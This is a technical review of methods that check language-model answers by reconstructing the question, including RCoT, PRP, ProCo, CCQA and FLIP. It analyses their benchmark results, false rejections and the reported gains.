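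The RCoT paper also tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer over several rounds. Its average rose from 74.7% to 76.1% in the first round but did not improve in later rounds, because the model tended to output that its solution was correct. RCoT's gain over its own baseline was about twice as large.

### What happens with a coarser comparison

To check whether the lists of conditions were needed to compare two short texts, Xue and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested ChatGPT again on three datasets.

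| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| Full RCoT | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| No comparison of the questions | 80.9 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| No comparison of the conditions | 80.1 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| One direct comparison of the two problems | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |
| Full comparison, but feedback without reasons | 80.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 |

Comparing the two problems directly, without lists, was worse than not checking at all. In Xue and colleagues' example about Rebecca's eggs, the rebuilt problem grouped the bananas and marbles too, and only the item-by-item comparison found this difference from the original.

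Missed errors can't explain the drop, though, because the original answer stands when the comparison finds nothing. Accuracy can fall below 79.0% only if the check flags correct answers and the revision then makes them wrong. On GSM8K, this must have happened on at least 4.8% of all questions. The full version presumably also rejects some correct answers, but the paper doesn't report how often, which makes RCoT hard to assess as a filter.

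How many false rejections a method can afford depends on what the revision does. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works this out for any check that triggers a second attempt. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs, D the share of flagged right answers that it damages, and π the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. The retry gains πR and loses (1 − π)D, so it pays only if

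π > D / (R + D).

Suppose a retry repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones. Retrying the flagged answers then raises accuracy only if more than a quarter of them are wrong. ChatGPT got only 21% of the GSM8K questions wrong, so at those rates, asking it to reconsider every answer would lower its accuracy. This probably explains the double-check results on AQuA and Date, although the damage there must have been considerably greater, since ChatGPT had more wrong answers to repair.

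### When people wrote the feedback

Xue and colleagues also wrote feedback on ChatGPT's GSM8K solutions by hand. Accuracy rose to 94.6%, compared with 82.0% for RCoT. When they removed their explanations and told the model only that its answer was wrong, accuracy was 86.3%.

The 12.6-point gap splits roughly in half. Without reasons, the model scores 86.3% when people flag the wrong solutions and 80.0% when RCoT does. The message is the same in both cases, so about 6.3 points come from people being better at telling wrong solutions from right ones. The other 6.3 points come from finding and explaining what is wrong, which adds 8.3 points when people do it and 2.0 when RCoT does.

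RCoT can detect a difference between the original and rebuilt problems but still miss the mistake in the solution. One problem describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies, and asks how many more movies than books someone has finished after reading 7 books and watching 21 movies. ChatGPT's solution treated watching 21 of 17 movies as impossible, changed the 21 to 17, and gave 10 instead of 14. In the rebuilt problem, a person owned 11 books and 21 movies. RCoT's feedback was that the original didn't mention ownership, and ChatGPT answered 10 again. When human feedback explained that the size of the series was irrelevant and only the numbers read and watched mattered, ChatGPT answered 14.

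That feedback nearly gives away the solution, so the 94.6% overstates what better detection alone would achieve. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count both human feedback and reference answers as "oracle" information, which an automatic system wouldn't have. They too conclude that the bottleneck in self-correction is producing feedback. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) got a similar result without written explanations. Models struggled to find logical mistakes but improved on all five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was.

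Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps much less. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models which of their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions were incorrect. The models corrected between 17% and 41% of them, while random guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. Xue and colleagues' result falls within this range. In their experiment, bare verdicts raised accuracy from 79.0% to 86.3%, removing about 35% of the errors, while verdicts with explanations removed 74%.

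Weak models may not benefit much even from perfect detection of wrong answers. LLaMA-2-7B got 72% of GSM8K questions wrong, and Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have recovered only 66 of 1,319 questions, because retrying rarely corrected a wrong answer.

### Errors that leave the problem intact

Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand and counted how often RCoT found the reason for the error.

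| Type of error | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 5 | 1 |
| Invented condition | 16 | 15 |
| Misread question | 5 | 3 |
| Other, such as calculation or logic | 0 | 55 |

RCoT found 26 of the 45 errors it was designed to catch, and missed about half of the invented conditions, the most common type among those 45. It found none of the other 55 errors, and a better backward solver wouldn't change that. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem miscalculates 12 × 8 as 86 and so answers 66. The more accurately the model rebuilds the problem from this solution, the more likely the wrong answer is to pass. Masking the 8 would expose the error, because 12x − 20 = 66 gives x ≈ 7.17 instead of 8.

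If these 100 errors are typical of GSM8K, even a version of RCoT that found and corrected all of its target errors would raise ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0% to only about 88.5%. Human feedback raised it further, so some of the advantage of human feedback probably came from correcting errors that comparing the original and reconstructed problems could not reveal.

Xue and colleagues suggest combining RCoT with prompts that have the model write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. The two would complement each other. In Hegde's experiment, 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, because the model had correctly carried out a mistaken plan or solved a misread question. Checking the arithmetic can't catch those errors. Having software do the calculation also looks more promising than asking the model to try again. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*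 (2025) describes detectors that use a model's internal states to flag arithmetic errors in GSM8K solutions, but prompting the model to reconsider the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

On harder problems, RCoT's three error types seem to make up a smaller share of the errors. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) classified by hand the errors that Llama-3.3-70B made on 583 problems from MATH. They counted 53 ignored conditions, 31 invented ones and 27 misinterpreted ones, which together made up about 18% of the errors. The corresponding share in Xue and colleagues' sample was 45%, though the two sets of categories don't match exactly. The largest group was faulty logic, with 230 cases. In 77 of these, the model applied a theorem where it didn't hold or mishandled its conclusion, which can happen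 even when a solution uses every condition in the problem.

RCoT would still be well suited to catching some of the errors. One problem asks for the smallest number of eggs someone could have, given that there are at least 200 and that one is left over whether they are packed in twelves or thirteens. Llama ignored the minimum of 200 and answered 157, and a problem rebuilt from that solution would presumably leave out the minimum too.

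### Deciding not to answer

A mismatch can also be a reason to withhold an answer, which avoids the difficulty of repairing it. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) have a model rebuild the question from its reasoning alone and abstain if the rebuilt question differs too much from the original. They compare the two questions using similarity measures and model judgments instead of lists of conditions. They scored each method by how often it either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong. Their method beat five others in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

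With gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the four models tested, the lead on ordinary grade-school problems was tiny, 85.1% against 84.7% for the next best method. On a set that mixes answerable and unanswerable word problems, it was 77.8% against 61.4%. A model that answers a question with a missing fact usually has to make the fact up, and the made-up fact can show up in the rebuilt question.

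## Checking and then correcting in a loop: PRP and ProCo

When an answer fails the check, a program can also have the model solve the question again, repeating the process until an answer passes. Wu, Jiang and Shen (2023) proposed such a loop in *Get an A in Math* and called it Progressive Rectification Prompting (PRP). PRP gives the model only its failed answers, not the reasons they failed, so it depends heavily on repetition. In May 2024, the same three researchers and three colleagues introduced ProCo (progressive correction), which chooses the masked condition more carefully and extends the check to names and phrases.

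### Up to five rounds

PRP first has the model answer the question using an ordinary chain of thought, without worked examples. A program then replaces one randomly chosen number in the question with X and has the model solve for X. If the model recovers the number, PRP returns the answer. Otherwise, the program asks the original question again, with a note that the answer is "likely not" any of those rejected so far, and checks the new answer with a new randomly chosen number. After five rounds, PRP returns the latest answer without checking it.

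Wu and colleagues tested PRP with text-davinci-003 on eight sets of word problems. Every problem in the last two sets contains an irrelevant sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Single chain | PRP |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.8 | 73.6 |
| SVAMP | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| AddSub | 84.8 | 94.7 |
| MultiArith | 87.0 | 96.3 |
| SingleEq | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| SingleOp | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| GSM-IC2 | 70.7 | 93.1 |
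| GSM-ICM | 62.5 | 87.1 |
| Average | 77.3 | 90.5 |

A PRP run takes at most 11 chains of thought: the first answer, five checks and five new attempts. A vote over ten chains is therefore a fair comparison. It scored 70.7% on GSM8K and 81.7% on SVAMP, 2.9 and 4.5 points below PRP. These margins are better evidence for PRP than its 13-point average gain over a single chain. Still, Jiang and colleagues got 79.1% on GSM8K from the same model by voting over 40 chains with worked examples in the prompt.

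### Right answers that fail the check

Wu and colleagues tested the check by giving it reference answers. It accepted 88.2% of them on AddSub and 89.5% on SingleEq. A stricter version, which masked every number in turn and required the model to recover them all, accepted 74.5% and 78.8%. The researchers concluded that masking one random number was more accurate. But the experiment included no wrong answers, so a check that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The stricter version would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers.

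On the problems with irrelevant sentences, the check must have rejected far more right answers than that. PRP averaged 4.1 rounds on GSM-ICM, where 62.5% of first answers were right. Since no question could use more than five rounds, an average of 4.1 means that at most 22.5% of the questions stopped after the first check. The check therefore rejected at least 64% of the right first answers.

Some of these rejections happen because the program randomly chooses an irrelevant number to mask. In one problem, Jean has three times as much money as Jane, they have $76 together, and Ada bought 30 tomatoes. When the program masked the 30, the model correctly replied that X was unknown, and PRP counted this as a failure. PRP would also have rejected the right answer, $57. But only one of the four or five numbers is irrelevant, so masking it can't alone explain a rejection rate this high.

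It may seem odd that accuracy on GSM-ICM nevertheless rose by almost 25 points. Let a be the probability that a fresh answer is right, h the probability that a right answer passes, and f the probability that a wrong one passes. If these stay constant and the loop runs until something passes, the share of returned answers that are right is

ah / (ah + (1 − a)f).

With a = 0.6, h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this share is 0.54 / 0.66, or 82%. Suppose half of the draws pick an irrelevant number, and the check then rejects any answer. That halves both h and f, so the share stays at 82%, but the average number of checks rises from about 1.5 to 3. Irrelevant numbers therefore do little harm until the rounds run out. Real runs do worse than this, because the questions still open in later rounds tend to be harder, so a is lower for them.

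The loop can also recover from a false rejection only if the model repeats the rejected answer. In one problem, similar to the one RCoT got wrong, a series has 10 books and 11 movies, and someone has read 13 books and watched 12 movies. The model's first answer, −1, failed the check. Its second, 1, was right, but the backward solver recovered 11 books instead of 13, so PRP rejected that too. The model then gave 1 again despite the note, the program masked the 12 instead of the 13, and the answer passed. But the note doesn't reliably stop the model from repeating wrong answers either. When asked how many apples each student gets if 42 are divided among 7 students, the model answered 42 twice before it answered 6.

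Wu and colleagues give only net gains for PRP, so there is no telling how many right answers the loop turned into wrong ones.

### Choosing the condition to mask

ProCo tries to avoid drawing an irrelevant number. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, use SimCSE, a language model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The program compares each sentence of the problem, sⱼ, with the final question sentence, q, and selects

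ℓ = argmaxⱼ cos(sⱼ, q),

the sentence whose vector points in the direction most similar to the question's. A number from that sentence becomes the key condition. In Jean's problem, a question about money should be closer to the sentence about $76 than to the one about tomatoes.

This measures what a sentence is about, not whether the calculation needs its numbers. If a single sentence lists the hours Dana worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, the program still picks one of the three at random, and it may pick Friday's hours, which are irrelevant to her weekend pay. ProCo also keeps the same key condition in every round, so a bad choice carries over to later rounds, whereas PRP would probably draw a different number next time.

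One of ProCo's examples takes two rounds. Jean is two years older than Mark, and two years ago Mark was five years older than half Jan's age. Jan is now 30, and the problem is to find Jean's age.

1. The model took half of Jan's age two years ago to be 10 instead of 14 and answered 19. The program masked the 5 and supplied the 19. The model calculated X = 19 − 15 − 2 = 2, which doesn't match, so ProCo rejected the answer.
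2. Told that the answer was probably not 19, the model worked out that Jan had been 28, Mark 14 + 5 = 19 and Jean 21, which makes Jean 23 now. With 23 supplied, the backward equation was X + 18 = 23. The model recovered the 5, and the answer passed.

The backward solver made a mistake in the first round too, since an answer of 19 implies X = 1. The mistake made no difference, because any value other than 5 leads to rejection.

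ProCo stops after three rounds, or sooner if the model gives the same answer twice in a row. Under the second rule, ProCo would have returned the right answer to the problem about books and movies without another check, and it would also have returned 42 apples per student.

### Recovering names and phrases

Questions about facts or common sense often contain no numbers, so ProCo has the model list the entities or concepts in the question and choose the most relevant one to mask. But more than one phrase may correctly fill the blank. For example, the model answers "Who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*?" with B. Traven, and the program then masks the title. When asked what B. Traven wrote, the model names *The Death Ship*, which is correct but doesn't match the original title.

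ProCo therefore asks the model to judge whether X could also be the recovered phrase if the masked phrase answers the backward question. Here the model agreed, because the same author wrote both books. This avoids a false rejection, but the check depends on what the model believes about the original question. If the first answer had been Jack London, the backward solver might have named *The Call of the Wild*, and the model would have had to know that London did not write *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* to reject that answer.

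The choice of masked phrase can also mean the check tests very little. For a question about which high school Harper Lee attended, ProCo masked "highschool". The first answer, that she didn't attend one, failed because the model reconstructed the masked phrase as "none". The second, Monroe County High School, passed because the model reconstructed it as "high school", but the name of almost any other high school would have passed too.

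Wu and colleagues tested ProCo with GPT-3.5-Turbo and with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They compared it with Self-Correct, in which the model reviews its answer for mistakes and then improves it. The table gives scores as percentages. The first four datasets contain factual questions, scored by exact match with an accepted answer.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, single chain | GPT-3.5, Self-Correct | GPT-3.5, ProCo | Mixtral, single chain | Mixtral, Self-Correct | Mixtral, ProCo |
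|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 69.2 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| WebQ | 38.2 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 55.1 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 49.8 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.1 | 87.1 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 48.7 | 65.2 | 49.2 | 44.4 | 54.3 |
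| MATH | 37.9 | 27.6 | 41.5 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 30.2 |

ProCo had the highest score in every row. The advertised arithmetic gain of 14.1 points with GPT-3.5 is over Self-Correct, which did worse than no correction. The gain over a single chain was 8.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 3.7 with Mixtral.

The loop uses fairly few tokens because it stops early on most questions. On WebQ, three rounds used about 1,220 tokens per question, roughly as many as five plain answers, and raised the score from 38.2% to 47.0%. Two more rounds added 0.2 points. Five rounds of Self-Correct used 3,446 tokens and scored 38.0%.

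### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models can't correct their own reasoning. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. After two such reviews, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2. When they used the reference answers to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on reference answers in this way. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-correction fails because models can't properly judge their own reasoning.

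ProCo's developers replied that a model can correct itself if the prompts have it recover a condition instead of asking it to find mistakes. Their figures for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K support this in part. Over three rounds, ProCo turned wrong answers into right ones on 8.2% of the questions and right answers into wrong ones on 2.5%. For Self-Correct, the figures were 7.6% and 9.1%. Nearly all of ProCo's advantage therefore came from spoiling fewer right answers. The recovered condition helps to decide when to try again, but it doesn't seem to make the next attempt much better. This is unsurprising, since "probably not 19" doesn't identify the mistake about Jan's age.

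The two positions are compatible, at least for numbers. A program compares the recovered number with the one that the backward question left out, so the model doesn't judge its own reasoning. For names and phrases, the decision depends on the model's own judgment.

The size of the gain is less certain. The two rates imply a net improvement of 5.7 points, to 84.3%, but the reported score is 87.1%. The difference matters when comparing ProCo with voting, as Huang and colleagues ask. ProCo's developers compared it only with a vote over three chains, which used more tokens and was less accurate. In a later paper, *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), they report that a vote over ten chains from the same version of GPT-3.5 scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 65.0% on AQuA. ProCo's score on AQuA is almost the same, at 65.2%. On GSM8K, ProCo is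 2.5 points ahead of the vote if its reported score is right, but 0.3 points behind if the score implied by the two rates is right. If its token use on WebQ is typical, it would still use fewer tokens than ten chains.

The GPT-4 results are harder to trust. ProCo scored 97.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on CommonsenseQA and 61.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 95.5%, 82.0% and 49.0% for a single chain. These baselines and the three for Self-Correct are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for the August 2023 version of GPT-4, measured on samples of 100 or 200 questions, but ProCo ran on a January 2024 version. ProCo also outscored the older model when reference answers were used to decide when that model should stop correcting (97.5%, 85.5% and 59.0%). If the baselines were copied, some of the 12-point gain on HotpotQA may be due to the newer model or a different sample.

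The later paper by ProCo's developers also cites the finding of Huang and colleagues with approval. In its method, StepCo, a separate model trained with reference answers finds the first doubtful step, and the main model rewrites the solution from there. With GPT-3.5, StepCo reached 87.0% on GSM8K, no better than ProCo's reported score, but 72.4% on AQuA. Over five rounds on GSM8K, it repaired 13.7% of answers and damaged 5.3%, which does add up to the reported gain.

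### Later tests of similar loops

Independent replications of PRP and ProCo are hard to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* covers 11 correction methods, and *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) compares several more recent ones, but neither includes PRP or ProCo. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* does include Self-Correct, under its original name, RCI. Averaged over newer models, RCI changed accuracy by +0.5 points on GSM8K, −0.2 on MATH and −3.7 on CommonsenseQA. Asking a model to review its answer now does less harm in mathematics, so ProCo's lead over Self-Correct on math problems would probably be smaller today.

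The most similar method with published results is *ProgCo* (2025), in which the model writes a program to check its answer. Some of these programs work backward. One starts from the predicted speed for the rest of a journey and checks whether it gives the average speed stated in the question. With GPT-3.5 and up to three rounds, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on MATH. A vote over ten chains scored 84.5% and 44.2%, so the loop again performed about as well as voting.

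Zou and colleagues later ran *ProgCo* on 1,190 answers from several models. It corrected 9.4% of the wrong answers and changed 3.7% of the right ones to wrong ones. Their own tool-based check corrected far more errors. ProCo's GSM8K figures, converted to the same basis, are about 38% and 3%. The models and problems differ, but the comparison suggests that a loop can leave nearly all right answers intact and still fail to correct most wrong ones.

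Piehl, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation*, kept PRP's cycle of checking and retrying but dropped the masked number. The model writes equations for software to solve and separately estimates the answer. The result passes if the estimate is within 40% to 50% of it. If it fails, the model retries with the estimate as a hint, rather than an answer to avoid. With GPT-3.5, adding the estimate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.9% to 82.2%, while a vote over five sets of equations reached 75.1%. The 40% to 50% tolerance is so wide that the check catches only large errors. In the pencil problem, the wrong answer of 116 would pass even if the model estimated the correct answer, 76, exactly.

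## Scoring an answer by how closely a regenerated question matches: CCQA and FLIP

CCQA and FLIP also accept an approximate match, but between two texts instead of two numbers. A model writes a question from the solution, and a program scores how similar the new question is to the original. This score replaces RCoT's condition-by-condition comparison, and it works for responses that contain no numbers. The drawback is that one wrong number hardly changes the wording of a question.

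### When the vote has no majority

*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025), short for cycle-consistency in question answering, starts with a majority vote over five solutions. If at least three agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise, a second model writes a question from each solution, and CCQA returns the answer whose question is most similar to the original.

The method is designed for models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, which often give different answers to the same problem. On GSM8K, no answer had a majority in 36.46% of problems, averaged over eight models. In those cases, voting picked a wrong answer 80.85% of the time.

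Models this small were bad at writing the questions. Given a solution about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, Llama3.2-1B produced a comment about subtraction, and Qwen2.5-0.5B made up a figure of 640 eggs for a week. Kim and Yoon therefore fine-tuned Flan-T5-base (about 250 million parameters) to write questions from answers. They trained it on reversed question-answer pairs from the training sets of GSM8K and two common-sense datasets, so CCQA needs solved questions for training but no reference answer for the question being checked. The fine-tuned model's version of Janet's problem was fluent, but it asked what she earns "if she sells 9 eggs for $2 each", whereas the original leaves the solver to work out the 9. Even a correct solution may therefore not lead back to quite the same question.

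The score for each regenerated question is

score = 0.4 × BLEU + 0.6 × cosine similarity.

BLEU measures shared wording. It calculates what share of the regenerated question's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the regenerated question is too short. Cosine similarity is meant to capture shared meaning. It compares sentence vectors, as in ProCo's choice of a key condition, here using vectors from a model called Sentence-BERT. A value near 1 means a close match. A good paraphrase might score low on BLEU but high on cosine similarity.

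If no answer wins a majority, CCQA ignores the vote counts. When two of the five solutions agree and the other three all differ, CCQA gives the shared answer no extra weight, whereas FOBAR would.

### CCQA's gains over voting

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Single chain | Majority voting | CCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.45 | 17.32 | 17.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.98 | 44.88 | 48.37 |
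| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.01 | 29.12 | 30.71 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 25.32 | 35.78 | 39.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.81 | 69.31 | 69.60 |
| Falcon-1B | 32.52 | 40.94 | 42.61 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.35 | 1.97 | 2.88 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 6.60 | 8.79 | 8.72 |

Llama3.2-1B answered about 45 more of the 1,319 questions correctly with CCQA than with voting, a gain of 3.4 points, while Llama3.2-3B answered four more. Qwen2.5-3B scored lower than the 1.5B model from the same family, so something probably went wrong in its runs. Across all eight models and six datasets, CCQA beat voting in 36 of 48 comparisons, tied in seven and lost in five, with an average gain of 0.9 points, which is too consistent to be pure luck. However, Kim and Yoon chose the weights 0.4 and 0.6 by searching for the best combination on reasoning benchmarks, and if those included the test questions, the search would account for part of such a small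 gain.

The paper's introduction highlights a much larger gap, 69.60% for CCQA with Llama3.2-3B against 53.83% for universal self-consistency. In universal self-consistency, the model reads all its responses and picks the most consistent one, which requires it to follow a long prompt. SmolLM2-360M couldn't do this and repeated the phrase "The most consistent response is" with one letter after another. Ordinary voting was a stronger baseline than universal self-consistency, scoring 69.31%.

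CCQA can only make a difference when no answer has a majority. On GSM8K questions without a majority, it raised accuracy from 19.15% to 22.11%, or about 14 more correct answers per model across the whole test set. The largest gain was on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, where accuracy without a majority rose from 36.88% to 48.03%, but only 5.79% of the questions lacked a majority. Five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so some of the solutions to those questions presumably contained no usable answer.

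### From a response back to its instruction

FLIP (flipped inference for prompt reconstruction) applies the idea to any kind of request, including those with no single right answer. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) show a model only the response and ask it for "a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response". The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the original one. It can be used to rank several responses or as a score in reinforcement learning.

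Their derivation treats the inferred instruction as a hidden variable. Let x be the original instruction, y the response and x′ an instruction that might have produced it. The probability of a reward r is then

p(r | x, y) = Σ p(r | x, x′) p(x′ | y),

where the sum runs over all possible x′. This formula makes two assumptions: the model infers x′ from the response alone, and the reward depends only on how x and x′ compare. If a response is detailed enough, nearly all the probability should fall on a few similar instructions. The sum then reduces to a single term, r ≈ s(x, x′), where x′ is the most probable instruction and s is the similarity. In practice, the model writes one instruction and a program scores it.

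The derivation justifies using one inferred instruction instead of many. It doesn't show that the similarity measures quality, because the second assumption is already that the response affects the reward only through the inferred instruction. Two responses that lead to the same inferred instruction get the same reward, so FLIP, like RCoT, can miss a wrong calculation.

For s, Wang and colleagues use the F1 score, which counts shared words and ignores their order. Precision P is the share of words in the inferred instruction that also occur in the original, and recall R is the share of words in the original that also occur in the inferred one. Then

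F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The program first removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

### A wrong number and a wrong question

Suppose two solvers get the pencil problem wrong in different ways. The first misreads 8 pencils per box as 6 and answers 12 × 6 − 20 = 52. The second forgets about the returned pencils and answers 12 × 8 = 96, which is how many pencils the school bought. A faithful backward solver might write these questions:

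| Answer | Regenerated question | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | A school buys twelve boxes of 6 pencils each and returns 20 pencils to the shop. How many pencils remain? | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 96 | A school buys twelve boxes of 8 pencils each. How many pencils did it buy? | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Both answers are equally wrong, but answering a different question lowers F1 five times as much as using a wrong number, because it changes many words in the regenerated question instead of one. Masking the 8 and requiring an exact match would reject both answers, since 52 gives x = 6 and 96 gives x ≈ 9.67.

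Ordinary rewording can also lower the score by more than the 0.06 lost for the wrong number. From a correct solution, the backward solver might write, "If a school purchases 12 boxes with 8 pencils in each and sends back 20, how many pencils are left?" This is the right question, but its F1 is only 0.54, and its BLEU is 0 because no run of four words matches the original, so either wrong answer would score higher than the right one.

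Embeddings would match the paraphrase, but they are not much better at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for instance 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoder models, such as Sentence-BERT, averaged 51%.

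That task is harder than spotting a changed number, because the model has to represent which number is larger. In another experiment, closer to what CCQA needs, Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding. Cosine similarities between sentences with neighbouring numbers were close to 1 and much more tightly bunched than when they embedded the numbers alone, because the wording the sentences shared determined most of each vector.

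### Choosing one response out of four

FLIP's results on a public benchmark fit this pattern. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests models that score responses. Each item in most of its subsets has one good response and three bad ones, so random choice is right 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues used four subsets with 1,313 items and tested FLIP with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was

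- 59.6% on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic,
- 27.9% on Factuality,
- 27.2% on Math, and
- 23.3% on Precise IF, which tests whether a response obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence.

The high score on Focus is largely due to how Malik and colleagues built that subset. They had a language model rewrite each request slightly and used answers to the rewritten versions as the bad responses. One request was for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad responses cover its effects on international relations, its environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion. Each answers a different question, which is the kind of error FLIP is meant to detect. The scores can still be close. In this example, the instruction inferred from the good response had an F1 of 0.341, and the one inferred from the response about public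 opinion had an F1 of 0.318.

In the Math subset, all four responses address the same question and three get it wrong. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the bad responses call it obtuse. An instruction inferred from any of these bad responses would probably still ask for the type of a triangle with those angles. In the FLIP paper's worked example from this subset, the question asks for a number of protons in multiples of 10⁹, and the rejected response gives the right number in a different form, 4.20 × 10¹¹.

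FLIP can catch a factual error if the error makes the response look like an answer to a different question. One model, when asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s, included several from the 2000s. The inferred instruction was for films released between 1991 and 2005, and its F1 was 0.186, compared with 0.381 for a correct list. A wrong director's name would probably not have changed the inferred instruction in this way.

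A stronger backward solver doesn't fix FLIP's weakness in mathematics. With six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP's accuracy rose to 70.3% on Focus but was 26.3% on Math, no better than with the small models. The same larger models reached 36.1% on Math when they compared the responses in pairs. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on Math as a judge, so the right responses are recognisable.

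Wang and colleagues left out the two remaining subsets, Ties and Safety. The responses in Ties are single words, such as "green" for a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and nobody could infer that request from "green". In Safety, the good response is often a refusal. A harmful request would be easier to reconstruct from a response that complies with it, so FLIP would tend to score compliance above refusal.

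They also compared several similarity measures on the four subsets they kept, using Qwen3 models to infer the instructions. F1, which measures word overlap, had the highest average accuracy at 37.4%, followed by BERTScore, which matches embeddings of individual words, at 36.1%. BLEU and whole-text embedding similarity, the two measures CCQA combines in its score, reached 34.9% and 27.7%. However, the embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large rather than CCQA's Sentence-BERT, and nobody seems to have tested CCQA's weighted combination on this benchmark.

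A model can also be asked whether the two questions match. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses a yes-or-no judgment of this kind as the first of three filters on a model's own solutions, followed by separate checks of factuality and correctness. A model can in principle detect that a 6 should be an 8. But when Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate the similarity of the instructions, accuracy was 31.8%, and when each small model rated its own inferred instruction, accuracy was 21.0%. A yes-or-no judgment is also of little use for ranking, because several responses may pass, but Lee and Liang only need to decide which solutions to keep.

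### What the 79.6% compares

The FLIP paper's headline result is a 79.6% improvement over model judges. This is a relative gain, averaged over three ways of using the same small models as judges. FLIP's average accuracy over the four subsets was 34.5%, compared with 17.3% for rating each response separately (a 99.4% relative gain), 21.0% for ranking all four responses together (64.3%), and 19.7% for comparing them in pairs (75.1%). The absolute gain was about 15 percentage points on average.

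All three judges scored below the 25% expected from guessing, largely because of the scoring rule, and these low scores make the relative gain look large. Wang and colleagues counted every tie and every unreadable output as an error, and a small model that rates responses from 1 to 10 often gives several of them the same rating. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties, so a judge that gave every response a 7 would score 25% under their rule but 0% under the FLIP paper's.

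Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a program can't get a reward from an output it can't read. They also report accuracy calculated only on valid outputs. In the table, "best judge" is the most accurate of the three judging methods in each row.

| Subset | FLIP, all outputs | Best judge, all outputs | FLIP, valid only | Best judge, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 |
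| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Precise IF | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| Math | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Average | 34.5 | 21.0 | 40.2 | 34.3 |

When only valid outputs are counted, FLIP's average relative gain over the three judges falls from 79.6% to about 30%, and nearly all of its lead comes from Focus. This comparison isn't perfect, because each method produced valid outputs for a different set of items. The two ranking methods did so for fewer items than FLIP, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those items were easier.

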